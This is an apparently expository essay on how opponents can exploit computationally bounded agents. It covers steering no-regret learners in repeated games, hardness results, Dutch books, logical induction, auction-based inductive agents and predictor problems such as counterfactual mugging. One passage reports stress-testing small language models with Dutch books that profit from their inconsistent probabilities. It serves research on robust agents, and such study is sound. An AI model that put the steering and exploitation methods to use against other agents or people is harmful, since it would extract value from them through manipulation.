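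In the prisoner's dilemma, Fortnow and Whang construct a polynomial-time agent that no computable strategy exploits well. The agent plays in phases, each twice as long as the one before. Occasionally, it tests whether a particular program would have produced one of the opponent's earlier moves. If so, it defects for a whole phase, which by its end makes up about half of all the rounds played. Any opponent that follows a program is caught repeatedly, so its average keeps falling back to 2.5 points or less. There is a strategy that averages 4 points against the agent, but no computer can carry it out.

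### What a hardness proof protects

An opponent who knows an agent's program may still find it hard to search for a strategy that exploits it. In *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* (AAAI 2017), Chen, Tang and Wang give the opponent the complete program of a polynomial-time agent in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, and ask whether any strategy can earn at least a given total against it. This question is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check, so no quick method solves it unless P = NP.

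The proof builds an agent around a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. The agent reads the opponent's opening moves as values for the variables. If these values make the formula true, the agent cooperates for the rest of the game, and otherwise it defects. The opponent can see exactly how the agent checks the opening moves but still has to find a sequence that makes the formula true. Once it has found one, it can simply store the sequence and play it.

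Limiting the agent's memory instead of its time changes how hard it is to find a best response relative to carrying it out. Chen and colleagues study agents that carry a fixed number of bits from one round to the next. An opponent can find a best response using a polynomial amount of memory, though the search may take exponentially long. In one of their two models of such agents, if a plausible conjecture about computation holds, the machine that carries out the response must sometimes be disproportionately larger than the agent.

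An NP-completeness proof shows that, unless P = NP, no fast method finds the best response to every polynomial-time agent. It doesn't show that any particular agent is hard to exploit. For example, an agent that repeats a ten-step pattern runs in polynomial time, and it loses to an opponent with 1,024 states. The opponent also doesn't need to play the best response, because it only needs to earn more than it cost to build.

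For real protection, an agent needs a secret that is hard to find on average. Like the opponent in the factoring game, the agent must produce hard problems with little computation. A randomly chosen 20-move sequence would work against an opponent who can't read the program. A formula would work only if the agent could quickly generate formulas that were hard to solve.

### Agents that learn from the totals

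Many agents adjust to their opponent during play. One popular method, the multiplicative weights update, tracks the total each action would have earned over all rounds so far. It then picks each action with probability proportional to e^(η × total), where the learning rate η controls how strongly the agent favours actions with higher totals. With a suitable η, the agent's average regret shrinks to zero, and game theorists call any method with this property "no-regret".

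In a zero-sum game, low regret limits how much any opponent can win. Whatever moves the opponent plays over T rounds, at least one fixed action would have earned the agent an average of V or more per round, where V is the value of the game. Otherwise the opponent could hold the agent below V by choosing moves at random with the same frequencies. An agent with regret R earns at most R less in total than that action would have, so it averages at least V − R/T per round.

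In matching pennies, V is zero, and the expected regret of multiplicative weights is at most √(2T ln 2) dollars by a standard bound. Over 10,000 rounds that is about $118, or 1.2 cents a round. The bound holds even if the opponent knows the method, the learning rate and all the totals.

But regret takes the opponent's moves as given, so it doesn't measure what the agent loses because the opponent chose those moves to influence it. This makes no difference in the long run in zero-sum games, but *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that it can matter a great deal in other games.

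The benchmark for the opponent's earnings is its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by announcing fixed probabilities for its moves and keeping to them while the agent plays its best response. Against any no-regret agent, the opponent can earn almost this much per round, provided that each of the agent's actions is sometimes the best one. To earn more, it has to change its probabilities partway through the game. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) reports that an opponent facing two or more learners may not be able to earn even its Stackelberg value.

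The payoffs below come from an example by Deng and colleagues, with the agent's payoff listed first. The one-cent payoff represents a small amount that, in their proof, depends on the agent's method.

| | Opponent plays "bait" | Opponent plays "switch" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | $0.01, $0 | −$1, $0 |
| Agent plays B | −$1, −$2 | $1, −$2 |
| Agent plays C | $0, −$2 | $0, $2 |

The opponent wants the agent to play C while the opponent plays "switch". But if the opponent announces that it will play "switch" more than half the time, the agent's best response is B, and the opponent loses $2 a round. If the opponent plays "switch" half the time or less, it earns zero on average when the agent plays A and at most zero when the agent plays C. The opponent's Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

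Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the agent always plays the action with the highest total so far. The opponent plays "bait" for the first 500 rounds. The agent plays A, whose total reaches $5, while B's falls to −$500 and C's stays at zero. The opponent then plays "switch" for the rest of the game. A's total drops below zero within six rounds, but B's takes all 500 rounds to recover, so the agent plays C almost until the end. The opponent collects $2 each time the agent plays C, or about $990 in total.

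The agent has done well as measured by regret, because it finishes with roughly nothing and no single action would have earned more over the whole game. But it would have earned nearly $500 by playing B instead of C in the second half. The game is not zero-sum, so the opponent's $990 did not come from the agent.

Always playing the leading action doesn't guarantee low regret in other games, and a learner that randomises switches actions more slowly. Deng and colleagues prove that the same trick works on all "mean-based" learners, including multiplicative weights. These learners rarely choose an action whose total payoff is far behind. The game has to be long enough for clear leads to develop, but the opponent doesn't need to know which mean-based method the agent uses.

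An agent can avoid the trap by meeting a stricter standard, low swap regret. Swap regret measures what the agent would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it used the first, such as C with B in the example. If the agent's average swap regret shrinks to zero, the opponent can't earn more than its Stackelberg value per round in the long run. Blum and Mansour have shown how to convert any no-regret method into one with low swap regret. If the agent has only two actions, low ordinary regret gives the same protection.

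### Finding the best way to steer

Deng and colleagues describe the general problem as steering the agent's totals. Each of the opponent's moves changes these totals, and the agent's choice depends on which is highest. The opponent must plan a sequence of moves that keeps the agent's choice profitable to the opponent for as much of the game as possible. The paper leaves open how to compute the best sequence.

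Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, show that unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method for playing against agents that use multiplicative weights must, in some games, fall short of the best possible total payoff by at least cT, where T is the number of rounds and c is a positive constant. The shortfall per round therefore doesn't vanish in long games. Their proof is a reduction from a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities when every distance is 1 or 2.

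This protects the agent less than it may seem to. The proof relies on an earlier result that no fast method can always find a tour within about 0.2% of the shortest, so the unavoidable shortfall could be very small. The proof also concerns games in general, but many useful games have special structure. Assos and colleagues list efficient methods for exploiting learners in auctions, contracts, and games where each side has two actions. In repeated auctions, a seller can take almost everything the goods are worth to a mean-based buyer.

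### How much deception gains

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, July 2026) studies agents whose choices depend only on how often the opponent has made each move. It concentrates on empirical risk minimisation, the rule from the 1,000-round example, which plays whichever action would have earned most so far. This is the best rule under the assumption that the opponent draws each move from the same fixed odds. A pool shark who loses on purpose before playing for money exploits a similar assumption.

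Ahmadi and colleagues count an opponent as honest if it announces fixed odds for its moves and keeps to them, even though each move is random. The best honest strategy therefore earns the Stackelberg value used by Deng and colleagues. The deception bonus is how much more the opponent earns from its best sequence of moves.

In one game, the opponent can earn a dollar a round by always making the move with the highest immediate payoff. If it instead makes a worthless move every other round, the agent keeps switching to the action that suits the worthless move, and the opponent wins a prize each time it returns to its better move. With a prize of $100, the opponent averages $50 a round. Its construction cost is the dollar it gives up each time it makes the worthless move. The agent earns nothing, but would have earned slightly more than a dollar a round if the opponent had always made its better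 move.

The bonus has no upper limit if the prize can be arbitrarily large. Even when no payoff exceeds a dollar, the bonus can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In matching pennies, for example, the agent's rule involves no randomness, so an opponent who knows the rule can work out the agent's next move from the counts and win every round. But there is no bonus if one of the agent's actions is strictly best whatever the opponent does, because the agent will play that action after any history.

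Ahmadi and colleagues construct a game in which the agent makes a damaging mistake only when the opponent's earlier moves balance out exactly. With five moves for the opponent and payoffs built from the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19, reaching that balance takes at least 12,900 rounds. The opponent earns nothing during those rounds, then profits from the mistake in the next one. No short repeating sequence of moves triggers the mistake, and the agent makes it only once.

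An opponent with only a few moves can find an exact best sequence. Because the agent looks only at how often each move has been played, the opponent can fill in a table with the best total for every combination of counts. For three moves and 100 rounds, the table has at most about a million entries. If the agent remembers only the last m rounds, a different method earns the opponent at least half the maximum and runs in time polynomial in m for a fixed number of moves.

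The opponent doesn't need to know the agent's exact rule if it has a list of F possible rules, each with a memory of m rounds. Ahmadi and colleagues have the opponent prepare a sequence of moves for each rule and learn by trial which sequence earns the most. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the opponent earns at least half the maximum over T rounds, minus an amount that grows like √(FmT). The method requires a move that gives both sides a payoff of zero and that the opponent can repeat to clear the agent's memory.

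The problem becomes much harder when the game has many moves and the agent remembers every past round. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, against empirical risk minimisation, it is NP-hard to get within any constant factor of the best total, even in zero-sum games. They prove that it is also NP-hard to get within T^α of that total, where T is the number of rounds, for any fixed α between 0 and 1. They don't know whether this holds for zero-sum games whose payoffs are whole numbers that grow more slowly than T, so the result may not cover long games with modest payoffs.

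Ahmadi and colleagues generated games with random payoffs between −1 and 1 and averaged 500 trials for each setting to see what deception typically gains. The gain was substantial in zero-sum games, where it grew roughly in line with the number of rounds and also increased with the number of moves. It stayed low in games where the two sides' payoffs were independent. They suggest that such games often have an outcome that suits both players, which leaves less to gain from deception.

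Zero-sum games are the safe ones for no-regret agents, because low regret prevents an opponent from making any lasting gain there. The agent in the experiments has no such guarantee, since it never randomises and an opponent can anticipate every move. Switching to multiplicative weights would remove most of the opponent's bonus in long zero-sum games. The agent would still be open to the kind of steering that earned the opponent $990, but the low bonus in the other random games suggests that such opportunities may be uncommon in games not designed to create them.

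## Bets against a reasoner who cannot finish the mathematics

Low regret limits how much an agent can lose in a repeated zero-sum game. An agent that bets on many different claims can also lose if its probabilities for those claims are inconsistent. An opponent who notices the inconsistency can combine bets that each look fair to the agent into what philosophers call a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses the agent money whatever happens.

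Suppose an agent gives horse A a 40% chance of winning a race and horse B a 35% chance, but gives only a 60% chance to "A or B wins". For each claim, the agent will buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true, at a price equal to the probability it assigns. An opponent sells it the bet on A for 40 cents and the bet on B for 35 cents, and buys the bet on "A or B wins" from it for 60 cents. The agent has paid 15 cents more than it has received, and it loses that amount whichever horse wins. If A or B wins, the agent collects $1 on one bet and pays out $1 on another. If neither wins, none of the bets pays.

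According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an opponent can make a Dutch book against any odds that break one of three rules. Probabilities must never be negative, must equal 1 for logical truths, and must add up when two claims can't both be true. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved in 1955 that odds that obey all three allow no such book, at least among finite sets of bets.

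Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, measures the most that an opponent can guarantee itself by

max over x, min over w, of Σ xᵢ(wᵢ − qᵢ).

Here qᵢ is the agent's probability for claim i, and wᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The opponent buys xᵢ one-dollar bets on claim i, or sells them if xᵢ is negative, and the sizes of all its bets add up to at most 1. In the horse race, the opponent does best with a third of a bet on each claim, which guarantees it 5 cents. By a known theorem, 5 cents is also the smallest change that would make the agent's prices consistent, in this case by moving each price by 5 cents, to 35, 30 and 65.

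### Checking whether the odds fit together

An agent can easily check three claims about a race, but n yes-or-no claims can be true or false in up to 2^n combinations, which is about 10^30 for 100 claims. Dragonevskiy cites the standard result that checking whether probabilities for a list of logical formulas are consistent is NP-complete, so an agent can't count on a fast method. Ordinary mathematics is harder still, because no procedure can decide for every sentence whether it is a logical truth.

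An agent can still protect itself against small books by checking every small combination of claims. Among 100 claims there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and for any fixed size, the number of combinations grows only as a fixed power of the number of claims. An opponent must then look for larger books, and without extra computation, it faces the same rapid growth in the number of combinations as the agent.

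Even a small book of bets can exploit a language model. Dragonevskiy tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as its price. Some books paired a claim with its negation, and others put the same question in two formats. If a model gives 60% in one format and 40% in the other, an opponent can sell at 60 cents and buy at 40 without knowing the answer. The books guaranteed profits of up to 15 cents per dollar of bets. Training against a program that searched for such bets cut the profit from negation pairs about a hundredfold, but half of the training runs produced uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy also rewarded accurate confidence.

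The 7-billion-parameter model looked consistent partly because it was almost certain about most claims. A model that is certain of a wrong answer may offer no Dutch book, but an opponent who knows the right answer can win nearly the whole dollar from it.

An opponent can also avoid searching for a Dutch book by constructing the claim it bets on. For example, it can multiply two large primes and offer a bet on the last digit of the smaller one. The product determines that digit, so the rules of probability require certainty about it, and an uncertain agent can be Dutch-booked with a single bet. The bet on the scrambled string works the same way.

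*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 to show how much the rules of probability demand. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. The rules require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so an agent that obeyed them would have to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

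### Superior knowledge

Philosophers disagree about whether an opponent who wins such a bet has exposed a fault in the agent. Rabinowicz argues in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (2014) that a Dutch book shows irrationality only if the opponent knows no more than the agent does, because even a fully rational agent can lose to someone better informed. The horse race meets this condition because the opponent used only the agent's own prices. The bet on the prime factor doesn't, because the opponent knew which primes it had multiplied.

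Rabinowicz says that a single bet on a logical truth can exploit only an agent that fails to recognise the truth or doesn't mind losing. His main claim is that an opponent can exploit agents who are competent at logic and mathematics and want more money only if they decide on each bet separately. An agent that looked at all three racing bets together would see that it was paying 75 cents for 60 and would decline. For a bounded agent, though, looking at bets together takes computation, and the number of cases to consider can double with each new claim.

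Joint decisions are even harder when the bets come on different days. Rabinowicz gives an example in which an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that tomorrow it will give some claim A a probability of 50% or lower. It also thinks that A would still have a 75% chance of being true in that case. An agent might expect this if it will have less time to think tomorrow.

Today, the opponent sells the agent two bets at prices that match these odds. The first costs $1 and pays $5 if the agent's rating of A drops. The second costs $15 and pays $20 if A is true, with a refund if the rating doesn't drop. If the rating drops, the opponent buys back the second bet tomorrow for $10, so the agent gains $4 on the first bet and loses $5 on the second, a net loss of $1. If the rating doesn't drop, the agent loses the $1 it paid for the first bet.

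The agent can lose money even if it knows the opponent's plan in advance. Suppose the opponent adds 10 cents to every bet the agent takes and will make tomorrow's offer whatever happens today. Each bet then looks 10 cents better than refusing it, but the agent still loses 70 or 80 cents overall. To avoid this loss, it would have to decide today about all three bets and keep to that decision.

In Bruno de Finetti's classical version of the argument, lacking computation does not excuse an agent. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Ellery Eells's objection that this standard is implausibly strong, because an opponent needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about an agent with no idea whether a sentence is a logical truth: 50% confidence seems more reasonable than certainty. Yet that confidence guarantees a loss of 50 cents if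 an informed opponent can force a bet. Guessing 0% or 100% wouldn't reduce the average loss if both answers are equally likely, because the agent would lose nothing half the time and a dollar the other half.

A more useful test of a bounded agent is whether it can resist exploitation by opponents who have done no more computation than it has. An agent that assigns 80% probability to each of two claims it knows to be incompatible fails this test, while one that assigns 50% to the value of a binary digit of π it hasn't computed passes, even though a faster opponent could win money from it.

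If one opponent keeps winning, the agent can also infer that this opponent knows more and stop betting. The same inference works whether the knowledge came from a tip or from a long calculation, so on this view, ignorance of mathematics needs no special treatment. This is a good reply to the charge of irrationality, but it protects the agent only partly, because an opponent can lose some bets on purpose to make the evidence build up slowly, as with the scrambled string.

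Someone who bets on a mathematical statement may never see it proved or disproved. Suppose an agent gives an open conjecture a 55% chance of being true and a 55% chance of being false. An opponent sells the agent a bet on each outcome for 55 cents and buys from it a bet on "true or false" for $1. Each bet pays $1 if it wins. The agent has to pay out on the last bet immediately, because "true or false" is a logical truth. It is then down $1.10, and its loss falls to 10 cents only if someone settles the conjecture.

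If the two probabilities were 45% each, the opponent would have to reverse the bets. It would pay the agent 90 cents for bets that might never pay, and it would charge the agent $1 for a bet that paid $1 at once. The opponent would lose 90 cents unless someone settled the conjecture. When bets may stay open forever, an agent is therefore safer if its probabilities add up to less than 100% than if they add up to more.

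### Prices that no fast trader can beat forever

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard, the logical induction criterion, that a computer program can meet. The agent publishes a price for a share in every sentence of a formal language, and each share pays $1 if its sentence is true. The agent revises the prices daily while a slow theorem prover confirms more sentences. A trader is a program that decides each day which shares to buy and sell at those prices. Roughly, an agent meets the criterion if no polynomial-time trader with limited risk can make unlimited profit.

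To state this precisely, let Pₙ(φ) be the price of sentence φ on day n, and let Tₙ(φ) be the number of shares that the trader buys that day, which is negative if it sells. Let W be an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence, with W(φ) equal to 1 for true and 0 for false. After day n, the trader's profit under W is

Σ Tᵢ(φ)[W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)],

where the sum runs over all sentences φ and all days i up to n. Only some assignments count on day n. They must agree with everything the theorem prover has confirmed so far and must treat "and", "or" and "not" correctly. The trader exploits the prices if its profits, over all days and all assignments that count, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The prices meet the criterion if no trader exploits them whose strategy for day n takes time polynomial in n to compute.

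"Limited risk" refers to the lower limit. Without it, a trader could qualify by buying a share every day in sentences that nobody ever settles, because its possible profit would grow forever along with its possible loss.

*Logical Induction* describes a trader that compares the prices of a sentence and its double negation, which always have the same truth value. If the prices differ by d dollars on a given day, the trader buys d shares of the cheaper sentence and sells d shares of the more expensive one, for a guaranteed profit of d² dollars. A gap of 10 cents earns it a cent a day. Prices that meet the paper's criterion can't let this profit grow without limit, so the gap must shrink quickly enough for the daily profits to have a finite sum.

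The agent finds its prices by simulating the traders. Each day it includes more traders from a list of all the polynomial-time ones and combines their orders into those of one large trader. It then looks for prices at which this combined trader makes no net trade. Suppose one trader buys 10 × (0.80 − p) shares of a sentence at price p, and another buys 10 × (0.30 − p). At a price of 0.55, the first buys 2.5 shares and the second sells 2.5, so their orders cancel. The algorithm also limits how much each trader can lose, because one trader's endless losses could otherwise offset another's endless gains in the combined total. An opponent that runs any program on the list can then make only a finite profit from the agent.

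For this to work, a trader's orders must change smoothly with the price. Suppose a trader is betting on the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents." If it could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at 50 or above, it would trade at every price. If its orders change smoothly from buying to selling, there must be a price at which it does neither.

*Math for AI safety* (2026)

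 is a survey of open problems for mathematicians, and the survey suggests using such prices to predict another player. The agent would price the sentence "the other player will cooperate" and adjust that price while it was still looking for a proof.

The criterion already lets traders choose which sentences to bet on and which side to take, so an opponent running a polynomial-time program cannot make endless profit by choosing the bets. But the profit can be very large, because the criterion sets no useful limit on losses by any particular date. An agent could replace its first million days of prices with nonsense and still meet the criterion, since a trader can earn only a finite amount in a million days. In a shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the same researchers acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds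 on how long that takes, and that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently.

The criterion also gives no protection against traders with more computation. Suppose on day n the agent prices the claim that the 2ⁿ-th binary digit of π is 1, and no polynomial-time program can predict these digits better than chance. The price will settle near 50 cents. An opponent who can compute the digits earns about 50 cents a share every day, forever. But with methods that take about 2ⁿ steps, the opponent's work doubles daily, and by day 60 it takes about 10¹⁸ steps to earn that 50 cents.

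Choosing the answer first takes much less computation, as in the bet on the scrambled string. Suppose the opponent scrambles a new n-bit secret on day n. If a polynomial-time program generates the secrets from the day's number alone, a trader on the agent's list can generate them too, and the agent's prices eventually become accurate. If the opponent picks the secrets by flipping coins, no program on the list can reproduce them, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

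### Auctioning each decision

An agent that must trade at its published prices can't refuse a suspicious bet. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) instead studies agents that choose from a list of options, which can include refusing. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives the actual reward, a number between 0 and 1. It doesn't learn the rewards the other options would have given.

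The agent also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. A bounded rational inductive agent meets two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

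Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction for each decision. Each hypothesis has an account, and its bid is the reward it predicts or its account balance, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the hypothesis with the highest bid, deducts the bid from that account and adds the reward it receives. In round n, the agent also adds an allowance to every account, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i. Each account's allowances add up without limit over time, so a hypothesis that keeps predicting a higher reward than the winning bid will eventually be tested again. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating its rewards on average in the long run.

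Suppose the agent faces a series of $1 bets that the opponent has rigged, like those on the scrambled string. Losing a dollar gives a reward of 0, declining gives 0.5, and winning a dollar gives 1. The agent has only two hypotheses: the first recommends accepting and promises a reward of 1, and the second recommends declining and promises 0.5. Both hypotheses' accounts start empty, and ties go to the first.

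| Round | Bid for accepting | Bid for declining | Agent's choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | accept | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | accept | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | accept | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.46 | decline | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.50 | accept | 0 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.50 | decline | 0.5 |

The agent next accepts in rounds 8, 13 and 22, and the gaps keep growing. Over 1,000 rounds it accepts 14 bets and loses $14, whereas an agent that always accepted would lose $1,000.

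The opponent could let the agent win some bets to make accepting look better. But apart from the allowance, money enters the accounts only when the agent earns it. With these two hypotheses, no mixture of honest and rigged bets can take more than $17 from the agent in 1,000 rounds. A realistic agent would have many more hypotheses, and if the one that recommends declining were far down the list, the agent could lose much more before relying on it.

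Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose that in each round t, one option guarantees a reward of at least Lₜ, and a fast program can identify that option and compute Lₜ. Then, in the long run, the agent's average reward will be at least the average of Lₜ. They describe this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. The guarantee holds regardless of how much computation the opponent has or how the opponent picks its secrets, as long as the agent can always find the safe option.

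The agent also learns to value lotteries, including ones that only look random. Suppose that in round t it can take either a sure payment of x or a payment equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. If no program within the agent's computation limit can pick out rounds in which the digits average anything other than 0.5, the agent learns to choose the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sure payment when x is above it. An opponent with more computation could offer only digits that are 0. The result about lotteries would no longer apply, but the agent could still take the sure payment, so it would average at least x in the long run.

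This protection requires the agent to do more computation than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. If each hypothesis runs in time proportional to g(t), the agent needs only g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly.

### When there is no safe option

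In matching pennies, no fixed move is safe, so an opponent who can predict the agent could win every round even if the agent meets both requirements. The agent could protect itself by flipping a coin, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on a source of randomness.

They also object to low regret as a standard. In one of their examples, an agent can take 0.5 for certain or choose an option that pays 1 only if the agent's program picks the certain payment. The agent learns to take 0.5, which is the most it can get. But its regret is still 0.5 every round, because the other option would then have paid 1.

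The agents consider only the current reward, so an opponent can exploit them in another way. Suppose an agent can take 0.5 now and keep getting the same offer, or take 0.6 now and get offers of only 0.1 from then on. It learns to take the 0.6 because that is the larger current reward. The guarantee about safe options still holds, but the safe option is then worth only 0.1.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of these agents playing each other can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed move. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, always defecting guarantees 1 point a round, so the agents can settle on cooperating for 3 points each.

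They can also settle on a pattern in which both cooperate in 35% of rounds and only the first cooperates in the rest. The first agent then averages 1.05 points and the second averages 3.65. The first agent doesn't switch to defecting, because it gets too few points when it tests that option. In the theorem's proof, the players set aside occasional rounds for testing, and in those rounds the other player makes the move that hurts the tester most. When the agent tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 2 points, it gets only 1 every time, so it can keep rejecting that hypothesis. The second player loses nothing by punishing the agent this way, because defecting is also its own best reply, but it has to know which rounds are tests.

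## Predictors who choose how hard the puzzle is

In the bet on the scrambled string, an agent that finished the calculation avoided the loss. Decision theorists also study problems in which finishing the calculation costs the agent money, because someone has predicted what the agent will do with the result.

One of these is counterfactual mugging with a mathematical coin. A predictor picks a far-off digit of π without knowing what it is. If the digit is even, the predictor will ask the agent for $10. If it is odd, the predictor will pay the agent $100, provided that the agent would have handed over the $10 had the digit been even. The predictor then computes the digit, finds that it is even, explains all this to the agent and asks for the $10.

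Paying now loses $10 and gains nothing, so an agent that considers only its present position refuses. But before anyone knew the digit, an agent disposed to pay could expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 on average, and one disposed to refuse could expect nothing. In the version with an ordinary coin, the coin might have landed the other way, but a digit of π could never have been different, so an agent that has computed it knows that the $100 was never available. Even so, an agent that gets many such offers about different digits earns more by paying.

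### Choosing a policy before the digit is known

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes that the agent decide in two stages. The agent improves its beliefs about mathematics by logical induction, the price-setting method from the previous section. Let n be the amount of computation it can do before it must act, and let f(n) be a much smaller amount. After f(n), the agent stops and picks a policy, which is a rule for turning its later beliefs into an action:

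π* = argmax E[U | the agent follows π],

where U is the agent's payoff, the maximum is over a list of policies π, and the expectation E uses the beliefs the agent holds after f(n). The agent then carries on computing up to n and does whatever π* recommends.

Suppose the early stage covers the first thousand digits of π and the full budget covers a million. If the digit is even, the agent responds as follows.

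| Position of the digit | Early beliefs | Later beliefs | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | even | even | refuses |
| 500,000 | 50% even | even | pays |
| 5,000,000 | 50% even | 50% even | pays |

In the second row, the agent pays $10 even though it has worked out that the digit is even. In the first row, it keeps its $10 but can never win the $100 for digits like this one, because the predictor foresees that it would have refused to pay.

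The agent could collect on more digits by making f(n) smaller. If the early stage covered only a hundred digits, the agent would pay at position 500 too. But it would then choose its policy using worse beliefs, and logical induction guarantees good beliefs only in the long run. The more policies the agent compares using poor estimates, the more likely it is to choose the one it has overrated most, so Demski lets the list of policies grow only slowly.

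He accepts this as a real trade-off and admits that he has no principled way to set f(n). The agent should choose its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns information it would do better to ignore, and he has no result that shows when that is. He calls the method "a dirty hack" that solves more problems than other dirty hacks.

Adding stages doesn't help much. The agent could use its beliefs after f(f(n)) to decide how to use those after f(n), and so on, but a commenter on Demski's essay argues that each extra stage gives more protection against learning too much while leaving the first decision to an agent that knows even less. The commenter also argues that no general solution exists, because an agent would have to think about a piece of information to know whether to ignore it.

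Choosing early can also protect an agent from extortion. In a problem called XOR blackmail, a predictor who never lies writes to the agent only if either a rare disaster has struck or the agent will respond to the letter by paying, but not both. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance and the predictor asks for $1,000. An agent that starts reasoning after it opens the letter may pay, because paying would prove that no disaster has struck. That agent gets the letter 99% of the time and loses $990 on average. An agent that refuses gets the letter only when the disaster has struck, and refusing doesn't make the disaster more likely. Demski concludes that policy selection learns to refuse.

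### A predictor who already knows the answer

The agent's early beliefs work well in XOR blackmail because they describe the predictor correctly. In the mugging, an opponent can make them wrong by computing the digits first and making offers only about even digits that are just beyond what the agent can compute at its early stage. The agent's early beliefs still give a 50% chance of an odd digit, so it adopts the policy of paying and loses $10 every time, even if it later computes the digit and sees that it is even.

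If a share r of all offers are cheats like these and the rest are honest, the paying policy earns

45(1 − r) − 10r = 45 − 55r

dollars per offer. This turns negative when r is above 45/55, or about 0.82. An agent that counts only the times someone asks it for $10 should use a threshold of 90%, because half of the honest offers end with a payment to the agent instead of a request.

The agent can tolerate so many cheats only because the honest offers pay so well. If the prize for an odd digit were $20 instead of $100, the policy would earn 5 − 15r dollars, and the agent should stop paying once more than a third of the offers were cheats.

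The opponent needs very little computation to cheat. It can calculate the first two million digits of π once and get about a million even digits, each of which it can use for one offer. If it asked about a prime factor instead, as in the previous section, it would not need even that calculation.

Winning the agent's trust is more expensive if the opponent makes the honest offers itself, because it loses an average of $45 on each one. If a fraction r of its offers are cheats, it earns 55r − 45 dollars per offer overall. It profits only when more than 82% of its offers are cheats, and that is exactly when the agent would do better to refuse. The opponent is therefore better off imitating other predictors who make honest offers at their own expense.

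### Thinking time that grows with the question

Few people would pay if the predictor asked about the third digit of π, which is 4, and they would say it's because they already knew the digit. But an agent that refuses whenever it knows the digit loses more honest offers as its knowledge grows, and an agent shouldn't have to wish it knew less.

One way to draw the line is to let the early stage think for a time proportional to the length of the question. At one second per written digit, the agent gets 13 seconds to consider the trillionth digit of π and 16 seconds for the quadrillionth. That is too little time to compute either, so it pays in both cases. It can recall the third digit within a second, so it refuses. It also refuses if the predictor uses a sequence that alternates between odd and even instead of the digits of π, because it can answer as soon as it has read the position.

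The wording of the question can change the agent's response. Suppose the predictor asks about the billionth digit but writes the position in unary, as a string of a billion ones. Reading the string out at one symbol per second would take about 32 years, but a computer can find the digit in minutes. The agent would know the answer long before the predictor finished asking, so it would keep its money.

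However, the rule does little to stop a cheat. Adding three digits to the position moves the question a thousand times further along π but gives the agent only three more seconds. An opponent who writes numbers in the usual way can therefore choose almost any difficulty, as long as it can find the answer itself.

A critic of the whole approach could say that what matters is whether the predictor computed the digit beforehand and whether it would really have paid, not how hard the digit is to compute. Difficulty doesn't appear in the formula 45 − 55r. The intuition about the third digit fits this view, because it is hard to believe that a powerful predictor didn't know that digit. Asking about a distant digit is also weak evidence of honesty by itself. People have computed more than 100 trillion digits of π, so a predictor who asks about the trillionth could have looked it up.

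The objection explains the agent's mistake in the rigged offers. The agent was right early on to give the digit a 50% chance of being odd, but wrong to assume that the predictor knew as little as it did. If it had put r at 0.9 at that stage, policy selection would have led it to refuse. But judging the predictor also takes computation, and a smaller f(n) leaves less for that.

### When the agent can run the predictor

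More computation can hurt an agent even when nobody cheats. In Newcomb's problem, an agent sees an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and it can take both or only the closed one. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and left it empty otherwise.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent's program in full, but it understands in general terms how the agent makes decisions.

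1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns whether the closed box is full.
2. It now treats the contents as fixed. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whether the closed box is full or empty, so it takes both.
3. The predictor knows that the agent will do this, without needing to run it, and leaves the closed box empty.
4. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent goes home with $1,000.

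A much simpler agent that always took only the closed box would get $1,000,000.

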